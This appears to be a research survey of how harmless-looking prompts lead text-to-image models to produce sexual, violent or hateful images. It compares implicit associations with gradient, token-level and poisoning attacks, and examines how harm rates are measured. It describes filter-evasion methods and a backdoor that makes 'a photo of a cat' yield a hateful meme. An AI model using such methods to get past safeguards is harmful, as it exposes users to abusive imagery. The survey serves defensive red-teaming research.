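How often a picture shows both senses of an ambiguous word depends heavily on the prompt. *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) tested 171 ambiguous words on 11 open models, using each word alone as the prompt and generating 50 pictures per model. Human reviewers saw only one sense, or neither, in about 95 percent of the pictures. Rassin and colleagues saw doubling far more often in DALL·E 2, but only two of their 17 words, "bass" and "date", produced both senses without a context that suited both. Most of the others needed one, as in "a fan at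 a hot sports event", which produced a cooling fan as well as a supporter. *Schrödinger's Bat* (2022) studied the same effect in Stable Diffusion.

The rate of doubling doesn't measure how often a model draws only the wrong sense. Kaplan and colleagues note that models often default to the most common sense, which is a problem for a user who means a rarer one. A word can also bring in a name that resembles it, as "bat" often produced Batman in Kaskov and colleagues' tests.

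Many systems translate prompts into English before generating a picture, and the translation can introduce double meanings. Kaskov and colleagues give the example of a Russian word that means only a romantic meeting. Its English translation, "date", can also lead to a picture of a fruit or a calendar. A filter that checks only the Russian text cannot detect this ambiguity.

### Settings that suggest harmful content

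A place, pose or activity can suggest harmful content, just as a racetrack suggests a horse. Quaye and colleagues found everyday settings among the words associated with sexual images, and they treat these "context-based triggers" as a separate group. A prompt that uses one looks harmless because it names only the setting.

Who is in the picture also affects how likely a prompt is to produce a harmful image. In *Distilling Adversarial Prompts from Safety Benchmarks*, Brack, Schramowski and Kersting (2023) searched a benchmark of more than 4,700 prompts that users had written for Stable Diffusion. About 1,100 of them contained no words from a list banned by Midjourney, yet had at least a 50 percent chance of producing an inappropriate picture. Among these, seemingly safe descriptions of women were especially likely to produce sexual images, which matches OpenAI's experience with DALL·E 3.

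Vague prompts leave more for the model to fill in. If a user types only "a wedding", the model must supply the clothes, the place and the guests, and it will probably use whatever was most common in training, such as a white dress. When the missing details concern people, the model may fill them in with stereotypes. OpenAI reported that DALL·E 3 had learned strong links between traits such as blindness or deafness and particular objects. *From Seed to Harvest* lists vagueness as the only method that entrants used "often", and reports that it also occurs in ordinary prompts.

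### Artists and styles

George Stubbs was an eighteenth-century English painter known for his horses, so a prompt for a country estate in his style may well produce a horse. Training captions link an artist's name to whole pictures, so the model learns the artist's usual subjects along with the brushwork. If an artist often painted nudes or violence, a request for the style can produce those subjects too. The prompt looks harmless because it mentions only the artist's name, not the subjects, and users often ask for styles.

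Artists' names recur in three sets of results. Brack and colleagues report that such names are common in their prompts. Yang and colleagues found that specialised style terms carried a higher risk than ordinary words. In the Nibbler data, nearly all of the 20 words most closely associated with sexual images were artists' names or terms from art and photography.

The Nibbler list is the weakest of the three. In 2023 many Stable Diffusion users added strings of artists' names to their prompts to improve the picture. If entrants who did this also submitted mostly sexual images, the names would score highly even where they made no difference. But Brack and colleagues describe prompts consisting of little more than one photographer's name that led to sexual images most of the time. Hardly anything else in those prompts could have caused the result.

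### Coded and culture-bound references

French speakers sometimes call the Eiffel Tower "the Iron Lady", a phrase that many English speakers associate with Margaret Thatcher. A model trained on enough captions that use the phrase for the tower can learn the link, just as it learns an ordinary name. Slang, euphemisms and insider references work the same way. They look harmless to anyone who takes them literally, including a rater from another country.

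The raters applied the label "coded language" more than twice as often as the entrants did. They may have recognised codes that the entrants had used without thinking of them as an attack, or the picture may have influenced them, since they saw it before they labelled the prompt. When at least two raters saw coded language, the majority did not consider the picture safe in 98.5 percent of cases, compared with 58.9 percent when at least two saw no concrete attack. Codes may be that effective, or a harmful picture may make people look for a hidden meaning in the prompt. Having raters label the prompts without seeing the pictures would help to separate these explanations.

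Cultural problems can also result from a missing association. Italians take chrysanthemums to graves, while Americans see them as a cheerful autumn flower. A model trained mostly on American pictures might add them to a get-well bouquet for a patient in Rome. Quaye and colleagues found entries that exploited such gaps, including gaps in models' knowledge of religious practices. The models produced offensive pictures because nothing in their training discouraged the combinations.

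### Ignored negation

A model given the prompt "a desk without a lamp" will often draw the lamp. Captions usually describe what a picture contains, so training data contains few examples of what "without" means, but the vectors for "lamp" still influence the picture. Negation is particularly difficult for safeguards because a prompt that explicitly rules out harmful content may look safer than one that doesn't mention it.

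*T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (2026) compares hundreds of thousands of negated prompts with matching positive ones. Depending on the model, the negated concept appeared equally under both prompts in 8 to 19 percent of pairs and was only partly suppressed in another 9 to 25 percent. In most of the remaining pairs, the concept was too faint to classify, so the failure rate among clear cases must be higher. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 and Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image scored about 0.09 on the benchmark's measure of sensitivity to negation, while all the open models scored below 0.038.

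It is unclear how much a better text encoder would help. In *Know "No" Better* (2025), a version of CLIP trained to handle negation raised Stable Diffusion's success rate from 20 to 94 percent. But *NegT2IBench* (2026) reports that the same replacement raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's score only from 14.5 to 14.9 percent.

The first test was easier. It had ten prompts, each asking for a scene without some object, and a picture passed if the object was absent. *NegT2IBench* has 4,800 prompts, which also negate properties and relations, and a picture must show everything else in the prompt, so "a non-wooden bench" still requires a bench. The new encoder may therefore be good at keeping a single object out of a scene, which is the case that matters most for harmful content, but ten prompts are too few to settle this.

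### Harmless elements that are harmful together

A black cat and a ladder are ordinary things, but a picture of them together suggests bad luck to people who know the superstitions. The harmful meaning comes from the combination, so the model can produce it by drawing only what the prompt describes. A filter that checks words one at a time cannot detect it.

Combinations of elements can also suggest something the prompt doesn't name, as "jockey" and "saddle" suggest a horse. A red suit, a white beard and a sleigh will probably produce Father Christmas, although each element's associations may be too weak to add anything to the image on their own.

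Entrants reported unsafe combinations in 164 submissions, but a majority of raters agreed on this label for only one pair. The raters may have preferred another label for the same prompts, since many combinations involve a social group and so also count as sensitive terms. They may also have lacked the knowledge needed to understand what a combination means.

A combination can also be harmful because of who appears in the picture. About a tenth of Brack and colleagues' 1,100 prompts concerned public figures, mostly in situations that could damage their reputation. The same scene with an unknown person would usually be acceptable.

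### Differences between sexual, violent and hateful images

The table shows how many pairs received each harm label from the entrants and from the raters. Quaye and colleagues counted stereotypes separately from hate. As with the attack labels, a pair could have several harm labels, and the raters labelled every pair.

| Type of harm | Entrant | At least one rater | At least two raters | At least three raters |
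|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 821 | 828 | 792 | 769 |
| Violent | 322 | 386 | 267 | 214 |
| Hateful | 36 | 119 | 14 | 4 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 150 | 22 | 3 |

These numbers don't show that models produce sexual images more readily than hateful ones, because the entrants chose what to look for and the organisers encouraged them to avoid material they found distressing. The imbalance persisted, though. Over four rounds the challenge collected 6,105 prompts, 3,748 of them unique, and the sexual category was eight times as large as the hateful one.

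The raters agreed closely about sexual images and fairly well about violent ones, but disagreed about hateful ones. At least one rater saw hate in 119 pairs, more than three times as many as the entrants had reported, though three or more raters saw it in only four.

People can disagree about what a violent image shows, such as whether a red liquid is blood or paint. With hateful images, they can agree on what they see and still disagree about what it means. A symbol's meaning depends on convention, which can vary between countries and change over time. The setting also matters, since the same symbol can appear in a museum display or a celebration.

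Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, tested how much the choice of raters matters. They had 637 people of different ages, genders and ethnicities re-rate 1,000 Nibbler pairs, with 20 to 30 ratings per pair. The original trained raters had missed more of the harm this larger group saw in the "bias" category than in the sexual or violent ones. Of the 450 bias pairs, simulated five-person panels of only South Asian, only Latinx or only Black raters would each have flagged 24 to 28 that panels drawn from everyone else would have passed.

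That is about 6 percent, and the share would probably be lower in an ordinary sample because the researchers deliberately selected pairs on which the earlier raters disagreed. They also combined hate with stereotypes, so their results don't measure how much people disagree about hate alone. Because they did not know the trained raters' backgrounds, they could not tell whether training or life experience explained the difference.

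Hateful content also has a less distinctive vocabulary. When Brack and colleagues applied Midjourney's list of banned words to their benchmark, it blocked sexual prompts at almost four times the rate of hateful ones. They attribute this to the list's focus on sexual terms. Quaye and colleagues found that almost every word associated with hateful images was also associated with another type of harm, and suggest that single words may not be what triggers hateful images.

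The scores for hate are hard to interpret because high ones partly reflect how few submissions were labelled hateful. Based on the entrants' counts, a word that appeared in four submissions, all labelled hateful, would have an NPMI of 0.63. If all four were labelled sexual instead, its NPMI would be 0.10, because more than half of all submissions had that label.

### Why so many entrants reported no attack

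Entrants chose "no concrete attack" for 754 submissions, about half of the total. The person who supplied 37 percent of the pairs could account for most of these answers, so the figure doesn't mean that half of the entrants chose it.

On the form, the label meant that it was unclear why the failure had happened. An entrant who had tried hard to get a harmful picture could truthfully choose it if they didn't know why they had succeeded. Quaye and colleagues nevertheless interpret the label as a sign that no attack was intended, which is what they had hoped to find. The form also had no specific option for artists' names, double meanings, settings or negation. Entrants who had used one of these could choose "other", but only if they recognised it as the cause.

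Some failures may have come from the random starting noise rather than the prompt's wording. If each of a prompt's 12 pictures had an independent 5 percent chance of being harmful, at least one would be harmful 46 percent of the time. Entrants tried about 12,000 different prompts and submitted about 1,240, so they had many opportunities to find a rare harmful picture. Running the same prompts again would show which ones fail regularly.

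The raters also had trouble identifying the cause. At least one chose "no concrete attack" for 1,224 pairs, but three or more agreed on it for only 342. Entrants and raters could see only the prompt and the picture, not the association the model used.

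## How these attacks differ from attacks on a model's internals

Anyone can get a text-to-image model to draw a horse without mentioning one by typing "a jockey at the racetrack". This requires no knowledge of the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what it draws. Many other attacks exploit those weights or the way software splits text into tokens. These different kinds of attack leave different traces and need different fixes, so a safeguard that stops one may not stop another.

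### Searching for a prompt that works

A gradient measures how a small change to each input of a calculation would change the result. Developers use gradients to adjust a model's weights during training. An attacker who has the weights can use gradients to adjust the prompt instead, so that the output moves towards a chosen target. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) calls this a white-box attack because it requires full knowledge of the model. A black-box attack uses only what the system returns.

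If the target were a horse, the search might end in a string of word fragments that nobody would connect with a horse, because the search measures only the effect on the model. Readable text has no advantage unless the attacker adds a condition that favours it.

Other attacks change a prompt's tokens until a filter no longer detects the request but the model still generates the target image. Attackers can do this by trial and error, without access to the model's weights. They can also use gradients to choose the tokens, so this approach overlaps with attacks on the model's internals. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, the only attacks on safeguards that produced grammatical prompts were the four that used a large language model to write them.

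Image models react to small changes in text even when no filter is involved. The survey cites an experiment in which adding five random characters to a prompt substantially changed the picture. The survey found no published defence against this kind of noise by mid-2024.

### Poisoning a model

An attacker can also change the model instead of the prompt. If someone trains a model on a few pictures of the Eiffel Tower captioned "a photo of a cat", users who later ask for a cat may get a tower. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied the harmful version of this attack, known as poisoning, in *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*. They considered a company that downloads a model from a public platform, or pays an outside firm to train one, without knowing that the supplier has tampered with it.

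The main tests used Stable Diffusion v2 and four hateful memes. Twenty mismatched examples were enough to make the prompt "a photo of a cat" produce pictures that closely resembled the chosen meme, and for some memes five were enough. For the meme that was easiest to plant, the generated pictures were up to about 81 percent similar to the original.

That figure measures the similarity between an image encoder's vectors, not the share of pictures that people would recognise as the meme. The same encoder gave a similarity of about 60 percent between ordinary pictures of cats and trucks, so a fairly high score doesn't mean much on its own. Wu and colleagues did not ask people to judge the pictures.

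The poisoning also spread to untargeted prompts. Requests for dogs, aeroplanes and trucks began to produce pictures with features of the meme, and the effect was stronger for things whose normal pictures looked more like the model's pictures of cats. This made the tampering easier to notice. The model's Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far generated pictures differ from real ones, rose from 40.4 to 91.9 on 2,000 ordinary captions for the same meme. A company that checks general picture quality would probably notice that change. A version of the attack designed to hide its traces raised the distance only to 49.4, which the company could easily miss.

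A poisoned model has also learned an association, here between cats and a meme, but an attacker planted it with a handful of examples. The link between jockeys and horses came from many web pictures. Wu and colleagues contrast poisoning with the "passive exploitation" of links that a model already has. They argue that someone who exploits existing links has to spread the resulting pictures to do harm, while a poisoned model harms the people who use it. Accidental associations can harm users in the same way, and a user who sees one bad picture cannot tell whether poisoning or an accidental association caused it.

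### Access, transfer, traces and repair

The table compares the attacks. M marks an entry that published tests or examples support, and R marks one that rests on reasoning.

| | Gradient-optimised prompt | Token-level changes | Poisoned model | Association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Weights of the model or a similar one (R) | Repeated attempts on the system (R) | Control over some of the training (M) | A place to type a prompt (M) |
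| How the prompt reads | Usually ungrammatical (M) | Often misspelt or garbled (M) | Harmless (M) | Harmless, though readers can disagree (M) |
| Works on other models | Sometimes, if they process text similarly (R) | Sometimes, if the filter and text encoder are similar (R) | Only if they are poisoned too (R) | Often (M) |
| Trace for a detector | Odd text that a classifier can catch (M) | Odd text (R) | None in the prompt, but worse pictures for other prompts (M) | Little in the text (M) |
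| What a repair would change | The prompt filter or text encoder (R) | The prompt filter or text encoder (R) | The weights, using the affected prompt (R) | The safeguards, the learned link or the training data (R) |

Associations should carry over well between models because developers train their models on similar pictures and captions. For example, Yang and colleagues' descriptions of harmless targets usually worked on all six models they tested.

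In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran 6,432 plainly worded prompts on eight open models, generating two pictures per prompt. Averaged over 14 content categories, 77 to 92 percent of the prompts produced at least one harmful picture, depending on the model. These rates overstate how well prompts transfer between models, because the researchers had kept only prompts that worked in trials on two of the eight. Many of the prompts also name the harmful content outright, so the results are better evidence about plain language in general than about implicit associations.

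There is no general reason to expect a garbled string that works on one text encoder to work on another. Attackers still develop strings on open versions of Stable Diffusion and try them on closed systems, which may succeed if the two process text similarly. Poisoning doesn't transfer between models in this way. Wu and colleagues got similarity scores of about 80 to 82 percent on three versions of Stable Diffusion, but they had to poison each version separately.

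One way to detect garbled text is to measure its perplexity, which shows how poorly a language model predicts it. For a prompt $x$ with $n$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the language model gives each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 86 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 86 equally likely tokens. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026), which deals with prompts for language models, notes that adversarial prompts often have a higher perplexity than harmless ones. But technical, multilingual and specialised text can score high too.

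This is likely to be a bigger problem with image prompts, which many users write as lists of subjects, styles and artists' names. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* reports a perplexity of 2,587 for the benchmark of user-written prompts that Brack and colleagues searched, and 86 for its own prompts, which a language model polished. As far as anyone knows, the users had not optimised their prompts against a model. A perplexity limit strict enough to catch optimised strings could therefore block many ordinary prompts, while a fluent prompt that relies on an association would pass.

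Repairing a poisoned model is difficult if its owner doesn't know which prompt the attacker chose. Wu and colleagues trained a poisoned model on ten pictures of an unrelated cartoon car. It learned to draw the car, but its "cat" pictures were still more than 75 percent similar to the meme. They recommend collecting reports from users and then retraining the model on the affected prompts with correct pictures.

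An ordinary association is harder to isolate. Prompts about jockeys, saddles or racetracks can all produce a horse, and correcting one prompt would leave the others. Weakening all the associations would also degrade unobjectionable images.

### Automated searches that find harmless wording

Some automated attacks produce prompts that a person might have written. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* tests five attack methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4. Two replace words with strings that look meaningless, and three have a language model rewrite the prompt. One of the string-based methods often got past a filter that looks for listed words, but it did the worst of the five against a classifier that works on the meaning of the text. The strings still had to encode a meaning that the image model could use, and the classifier could detect that meaning too.

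The rewritten prompts got past the classifier much more often because they suggested the harmful content through metaphors and other indirect language. Members of the same research team developed the most effective of the three methods, so an independent comparison would be useful. The experiment started from prompts written to produce harmful pictures, so it is a poor guide to how models produce such pictures by accident.

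A prompt can be implicitly adversarial whether a person or a program found it. A program might try thousands of sentences before finding that "a jockey at the racetrack" produces a horse, but the sentence works for the same reason it would if a person had thought of it. A detector that looks for signs of machine optimisation will probably miss such a prompt, even if a program found it. Automated red-teaming, as in Ma and colleagues' work, searches for these prompts so that developers can find them first.

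A fluent prompt does not necessarily rely on an association, because a search could also find a readable sentence that exploits a peculiarity of one text encoder. Rewording the prompt and trying it on an unrelated model would help distinguish the two cases. An association should usually survive both changes, but a prompt that depends on particular tokens will probably stop working when those tokens change.

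The effect of a poisoned prompt should persist when the prompt is reworded but disappear when it is given to a clean model. Wu and colleagues confirmed the first prediction, finding that asking for "an image" or "a picture" of a cat instead of "a photo" made almost no difference. Comparisons between models would still need careful interpretation, because two models can share a text encoder and therefore its peculiarities.

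Even odd-looking text can exploit an association that a model has learned. The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes work in which a few characters from other alphabets, chosen because they look like Latin letters, pushed pictures towards cultural stereotypes. The models had apparently learned to associate a script with the people who use it. A filter could catch such prompts by checking for mixed alphabets, but the stereotype would remain in the model.

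### Whether a harmful association is a flaw

Association-based attacks arguably exploit no technical flaw. The model draws as it was trained to, and the safeguards fail to recognise the result. OpenAI's explanation of visual synonyms supports this view, since the company blamed weak input classifiers.

The usual definition of a software vulnerability does not fit well either. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) quotes it from the programme that catalogues publicly known vulnerabilities. It requires a weakness that someone can exploit to damage a component's confidentiality, integrity or availability. An unrequested horse in an image doesn't expose confidential information or make the system unavailable. One could stretch "integrity" to cover a wrong picture, but then almost any mistake by a model would count as a vulnerability.

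Companies make a similar distinction when they pay outsiders to report problems. On its page for security researchers, OpenAI says that model safety issues are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a second programme, which accepts safety problems that are not security vulnerabilities but excludes jailbreaks. It may reward other flaws if they lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps", which a diffuse association would be unlikely to have. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google also excludes jailbreaks, because it does not consider rewards "the right format for addressing content-related issues".

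These rules are weak evidence that the models have no flaw. Both companies ask people to report content problems through other channels. OpenAI excludes these problems because they are hard to fix, but a problem that takes months of research can still be a defect.

The opposing view is that a model that has learned harmful associations is defective because its data and training were flawed. Wu and colleagues attribute the unsafe behaviour that prompts can "unlock" to unsafe and biased training data. Their experiment also provides an argument against the claim that there is no flaw. A poisoned model draws exactly what its training taught it to draw, but it is still defective, so a behaviour is not acceptable just because the model learned it in training.

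A defender of the first view could reply that poisoning adds a link the developer never wanted. But developers don't want everyday descriptions of women to produce sexual pictures either. The reply is more convincing for elements that are harmful only in combination, since there may be nothing wrong with the training pictures of a black cat or a ladder.

Cattell and colleagues propose the broader term "flaw" for unexpected behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". The term covers bias and other problems that are not security vulnerabilities. But Cattell and colleagues define scope to include known limitations, so a company could list unsolicited sexual images as a limitation and then argue that they are not a flaw.

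*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by counting as a flaw any conditions or behaviour that allow someone to violate a safety policy, whether or not anyone means harm. An implicitly adversarial prompt that produces a forbidden image reveals a flaw in this sense. The definition applies to the whole system, so it doesn't settle whether the fault lies in the model or in the filters around it.

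Comparing the picture with a reasonable reading of the prompt helps to locate the fault. If a user asks for a desk without a lamp and gets a lamp, the model has made a mistake, and it would have done so even in a system with no filters. The same is true when it draws the wrong sense of a word or adds nudity to an everyday description. But if a user asks for red liquid and the result looks like blood, the model has followed the prompt, and only a safeguard can be at fault. An artist's style is a less clear case, because a picture in the style of Stubbs may reasonably include a horse. The claim that these attacks exploit no technical flaw is therefore true of only some kinds of association.

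Cattell and colleagues point out that people expect machine-learning models to make some mistakes, so a report usually needs statistical evidence, although some outputs are unacceptable even once. For an image model, this means reporting how often the prompt produces a bad picture over many runs.

The choice of definition also affects where a report goes and what happens to it. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting problems with AI and found that some accept only vulnerabilities and others only incidents. Organisations that receive reports seldom pass them on. Someone who finds a harmful association that several models share may therefore have to report it to each developer separately, and one developer may treat it as a flaw while another treats it as a content complaint.

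## How often harmless wording yields harmful images

Published tests of image models have found harmful pictures in anywhere from 0.5 percent to more than 90 percent of cases. The rate depends on the model, which prompts the researchers chose, how many pictures they generated from each prompt, who or what judged the pictures, and which attempts they counted.

### What a rate measures

Suppose that a researcher writes 1,000 prompts for country lanes, none of which mentions a horse, and that 5 percent of the resulting pictures contain one anyway. This is a rate per picture. A rate per prompt instead counts the prompts that produced a horse at least once. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) defines both for harmful pictures. With $N$ prompts and $K$ pictures from each, they are

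$$R_{\text{picture}} = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} b_{i,k} \qquad\qquad R_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{k}\, b_{i,k}$$

where $b_{i,k}$ is 1 if the judge finds picture $k$ from prompt $i$ harmful, and 0 otherwise. The maximum is 1 as soon as one of a prompt's pictures is harmful.

The rate per prompt rises with the number of pictures. If each picture independently has a 5 percent chance of containing a horse, the chance of at least one horse in four pictures is about 19 percent:

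$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^4 \approx 0.185$$

Two pictures would give about 10 percent, three about 14 percent and ten about 40 percent. A study that generates ten pictures per prompt can therefore report a rate four times as high as one that generates two, even with the same model and prompts.

This calculation assumes that every prompt carries the same risk. If 50 of the 1,000 prompts always produced a horse and the other 950 never did, the rate per picture would still be 5 percent, but the rate per prompt would also be 5 percent, no matter how many pictures the researcher generated. Most real collections will fall between these extremes, so converting one rate into the other requires the results for each prompt.

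The rate also depends on whether refused prompts are counted. If a system refuses 400 of 1,000 prompts and 60 of the other 600 lead to a harmful picture, the rate is 6 percent of all prompts but 10 percent of the accepted ones. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports refusals as a share of all requests but scores harm only in the pictures that came back, so a model that refused more requests would not necessarily get a better harm score.

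*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) generated 82,880 pictures with seven publicly available models. The study disabled all external safeguards to measure the models' own tendencies, so people who use the same models through a filtered service would probably see fewer harmful pictures.

### Prompts selected for their link to harm

ImplicitBench, a 2024 benchmark by Yang and colleagues, is an early attempt to measure how often prompts without openly harmful words produce harmful images. The researchers searched Lexica, a website where users share prompts, for violent, pornographic, disturbing and hateful content. They removed every prompt that contained a word from an existing list of unsafe terms, which left more than 2,000. Each model generated four pictures per prompt. A picture counted as harmful if it was flagged by either the safety checker that comes with Stable Diffusion or a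 classifier that sorts pictures into types of harm.

| Model | Flagged by either classifier | Flagged by the Stable Diffusion checker |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 33.4% | 14.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 30.5% | 7.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 30.1% | 8.4% |
| Midjourney | 27.4% | 6.3% |
| DALL·E 3 | 17.8% | 4.9% |
| DALL·E 2 | 13.3% | 6.5% |

It is unclear whether these are rates per picture or per prompt. Yang and colleagues write that a prompt succeeds if either classifier flags an image, but they label the results as percentages of images. If the figures count prompts, the 33.4 percent for Stable Diffusion 1.5 could mean that the classifiers flagged anywhere from about 10 to 33 percent of the pictures.

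Yang and colleagues also describe Midjourney as safer than the DALL·E models, although its rate is higher. Both could be true if Midjourney refused many prompts and the figures cover only the prompts it accepted.

None of the researchers' counts shows how often ordinary use leads to harmful images. If someone searched Lexica for horses and deleted every prompt containing the word "horse", many of the remaining prompts would be about jockeys, stables and cavalry, so horses would appear in a far higher share of their pictures than for prompts in general. If one in every 1,000 ordinary prompts resembled those in ImplicitBench, and the others never produced harmful images, a rate of 33 percent in the collection would mean a rate of about 0.03 percent in ordinary use.

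Deleting listed words doesn't make a prompt harmless, because the prompt can still describe violence openly in words the list omits. Some of the successes in ImplicitBench are probably blunt requests that a human reader would have immediately recognised as harmful.

The prompts in T2I-RiskyPrompt, the plainly worded benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, are even further from everyday use. The researchers started with 12,251 risky prompts and had GPT-4o rewrite most of them to make the risky meaning clear. They then removed near-duplicates and prompts that failed in trials on two models, which left about half. The benchmark's 14 subcategories include company logos, cartoon characters and political figures as well as sexual and violent content, so some of the "risky" pictures would not count as harmful elsewhere.

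The models' average rates ranged from 77 percent for PixArt to 92 percent for Stable Diffusion 3, but rates varied widely by type of content. PixArt produced explicit sexual images for only 21 percent of the prompts in that subcategory, compared with 98 percent for Stable Diffusion 1.4, but its rates for the two violent subcategories were above 90 percent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that PixArt's developers built in a safeguard against sexual images and did little about other types of harmful content.

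For each prompt, the researchers specified which harmful element the judge should look for, and with this information it correctly recognised 91.8 percent of risky images. This method works well when researchers know in advance what a prompt is likely to produce, but it would be less useful for harmful images produced by accident, where nobody knows what to look for.

Zhang and colleagues also compared their prompts with older collections, including the user-written benchmark in which Brack and colleagues had found seemingly harmless prompts. For this comparison, which covers pornographic, violent, disturbing and illegal content, they generated one picture per prompt instead of two and used two general-purpose classifiers. The models are listed from least to most capable, according to a ranking published with HiDream, the last model listed.

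| Model | Flagged pictures, T2I-RiskyPrompt | Flagged pictures, user-written prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 69.0% | 33.6% |
| PixArt | 69.9% | 33.4% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| FLUX | 75.8% | 23.1% |
| CogView4 | 76.6% | 25.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 78.5% | 32.1% |
| Janus-Pro | 85.3% | 57.4% |
| HiDream | 76.5% | 22.4% |
| Average | 74.1% | 32.0% |

The models, classifiers and number of pictures were the same in both columns, so the choice of prompts alone more than doubled the average. Zhang and colleagues see the lower rate as a weakness of the older collections, whose prompts they consider ambiguous and dependent on chance. Ambiguous prompts are more relevant to the study of implicitly adversarial prompts, because a prompt with a clear risky meaning doesn't read as harmless.

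### Whether newer models do worse

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models tend to carry greater risks. They think this is because such models follow instructions better and can draw complicated scenes, such as a theft, that depend on how people and objects relate. The first column partly supports their conclusion, although Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX had an advantage because the researchers had used them to select the prompts.

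The second column doesn't show the same trend. HiDream, the most capable model in the ranking, had the lowest rate on user-written prompts, followed by FLUX. Janus-Pro is a striking exception. A model that follows instructions closely will draw a harmful scene if the prompt clearly describes one, but may be less likely to add harmful content that the prompt doesn't call for.

*No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026. The share of images that its classifier judged unsafe rose by about 6 percentage points per year. Images of hate and self-harm increased most steeply, while nudity stayed flat, perhaps because developers filter sexual content more carefully than other types. But nine in ten test prompts were unsafe or adversarial, so this trend too may mainly reflect models getting better at drawing what people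 ask for.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that realism is a cause. Friedrich and colleagues took a model that they had trained on data containing no pictures that their classifier labelled unsafe, then trained it further on a small set of attractive, safe pictures. Its unsafe share rose from 16.6 to 25.3 percent, possibly because the model became better at drawing things it could already combine from harmless parts. Size alone made almost no difference, as a model with three times as many parameters had an unsafe share of 16.3 percent.

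These results suggest that newer models are often more reliable at producing harmful images when a prompt asks for them, but they provide little evidence that newer models add harmful content to harmless requests more often.

### How much depends on the judge

An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on the image classifier. Ma and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if OpenAI's text moderation tool accepted the prompt and the image classifier labelled at least one of three pictures harmful. For one existing method on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the success rate was 50.1 percent when Google's Gemma 3 classified the pictures and 43.4 percent with LLaVA Guard, a model trained to recognise unsafe images. With SafeSearch, a commercial classifier from Google, the rate was 1.3 percent.

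Ma and colleagues say the figure is low because SafeSearch mainly covers adult and violent content and is cautious in flagging pictures. Their own definition of harm is much broader, with 11 categories that include political content, health and spam. An election poster or a screen full of pop-up advertisements can therefore count as a successful attack, though SafeSearch isn't designed to detect either.

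Results for individual categories help to distinguish the effect of scope from that of caution. They come from applying the same method to a safety-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 2.1, where the overall rate was 30.0 percent with Gemma 3 and 0.6 percent with SafeSearch.

| Category | Judged by Gemma 3 | Judged by SafeSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 19.0% | 3.5% |
| Violent | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| All 11 categories, average | 30.0% | 0.6% |

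If SafeSearch had agreed with Gemma 3 on every sexual and violent picture and had flagged nothing else, its average would have been

$$\frac{19.0 + 2.0}{11} \approx 1.9 \text{ percent}$$

Scope could therefore explain the fall from 30 to about 2 percent. The remaining difference is smaller in absolute terms but still important, since SafeSearch found less than a fifth as many successes as Gemma 3 in the sexual category. Either SafeSearch missed sexual images or Gemma 3 flagged acceptable ones. How much each cause contributes may differ on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

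The success rate based on human judgements also varies, depending on how many assessors must agree. Ma and colleagues had three trained people assess 220 prompt-picture pairs for each method and model, judging whether the prompt looked harmless and whether the picture was harmful. For the same method on FLUX.1-schnell, the success rate was 30.5 percent if one person's agreement was enough, 5.0 percent if a majority had to agree, and 0.6 percent if all three did. The automated rates on that model were 49.3, 40.5 and 0.9 percent.

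The majority's 5 percent and Gemma 3's 49 percent differ partly because they were counted differently. In the automated rates, each prompt had three chances to produce a harmful picture, whereas people judged one pair of prompt and picture at a time. If they saw one of the three pictures at random, this could reduce 49 percent to about 20 percent, but not to 5. The raters may also have recognised harmful intent in prompts that the moderation tool had accepted, and those attempts would then count as failures whatever the picture showed.

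A classifier can also be unreliable because it wasn't built to detect the harm in question. Zhu and colleagues tested five existing safety detectors on 500 images that people had confirmed as harmful, mostly because of how someone could use them. Given only the images, the detectors caught between 1.6 and 44 percent. A study that relied on the weakest detector would have reported almost none of these images as harmful.

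### Prompts chosen to be safe

The tests so far use prompts that researchers expected to produce unsafe images. Friedrich and colleagues also ran 1,000 safe prompts, one picture each, on seven versions of a research model. The versions were trained on different amounts of data, of which 0 to 9.6 percent was unsafe. Their classifier flagged 5 to 15 of the 1,000 pictures from each version, and 71 of the 7,000 overall, or about 1 percent. On the 9,000 unsafe and adversarial prompts, the rates were 18 to 29 percent.

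Friedrich and colleagues regard the 1 percent as noise from the classifier, meaning that many or all of the flagged pictures may be harmless. This is a common problem when the thing a test looks for is rare. Let $q$ be the true share of harmful pictures, $r$ the share of them that the classifier catches, and $f$ the share of harmless pictures that it wrongly flags. The rate it reports is

$$q_{\text{reported}} = rq + f(1-q)$$

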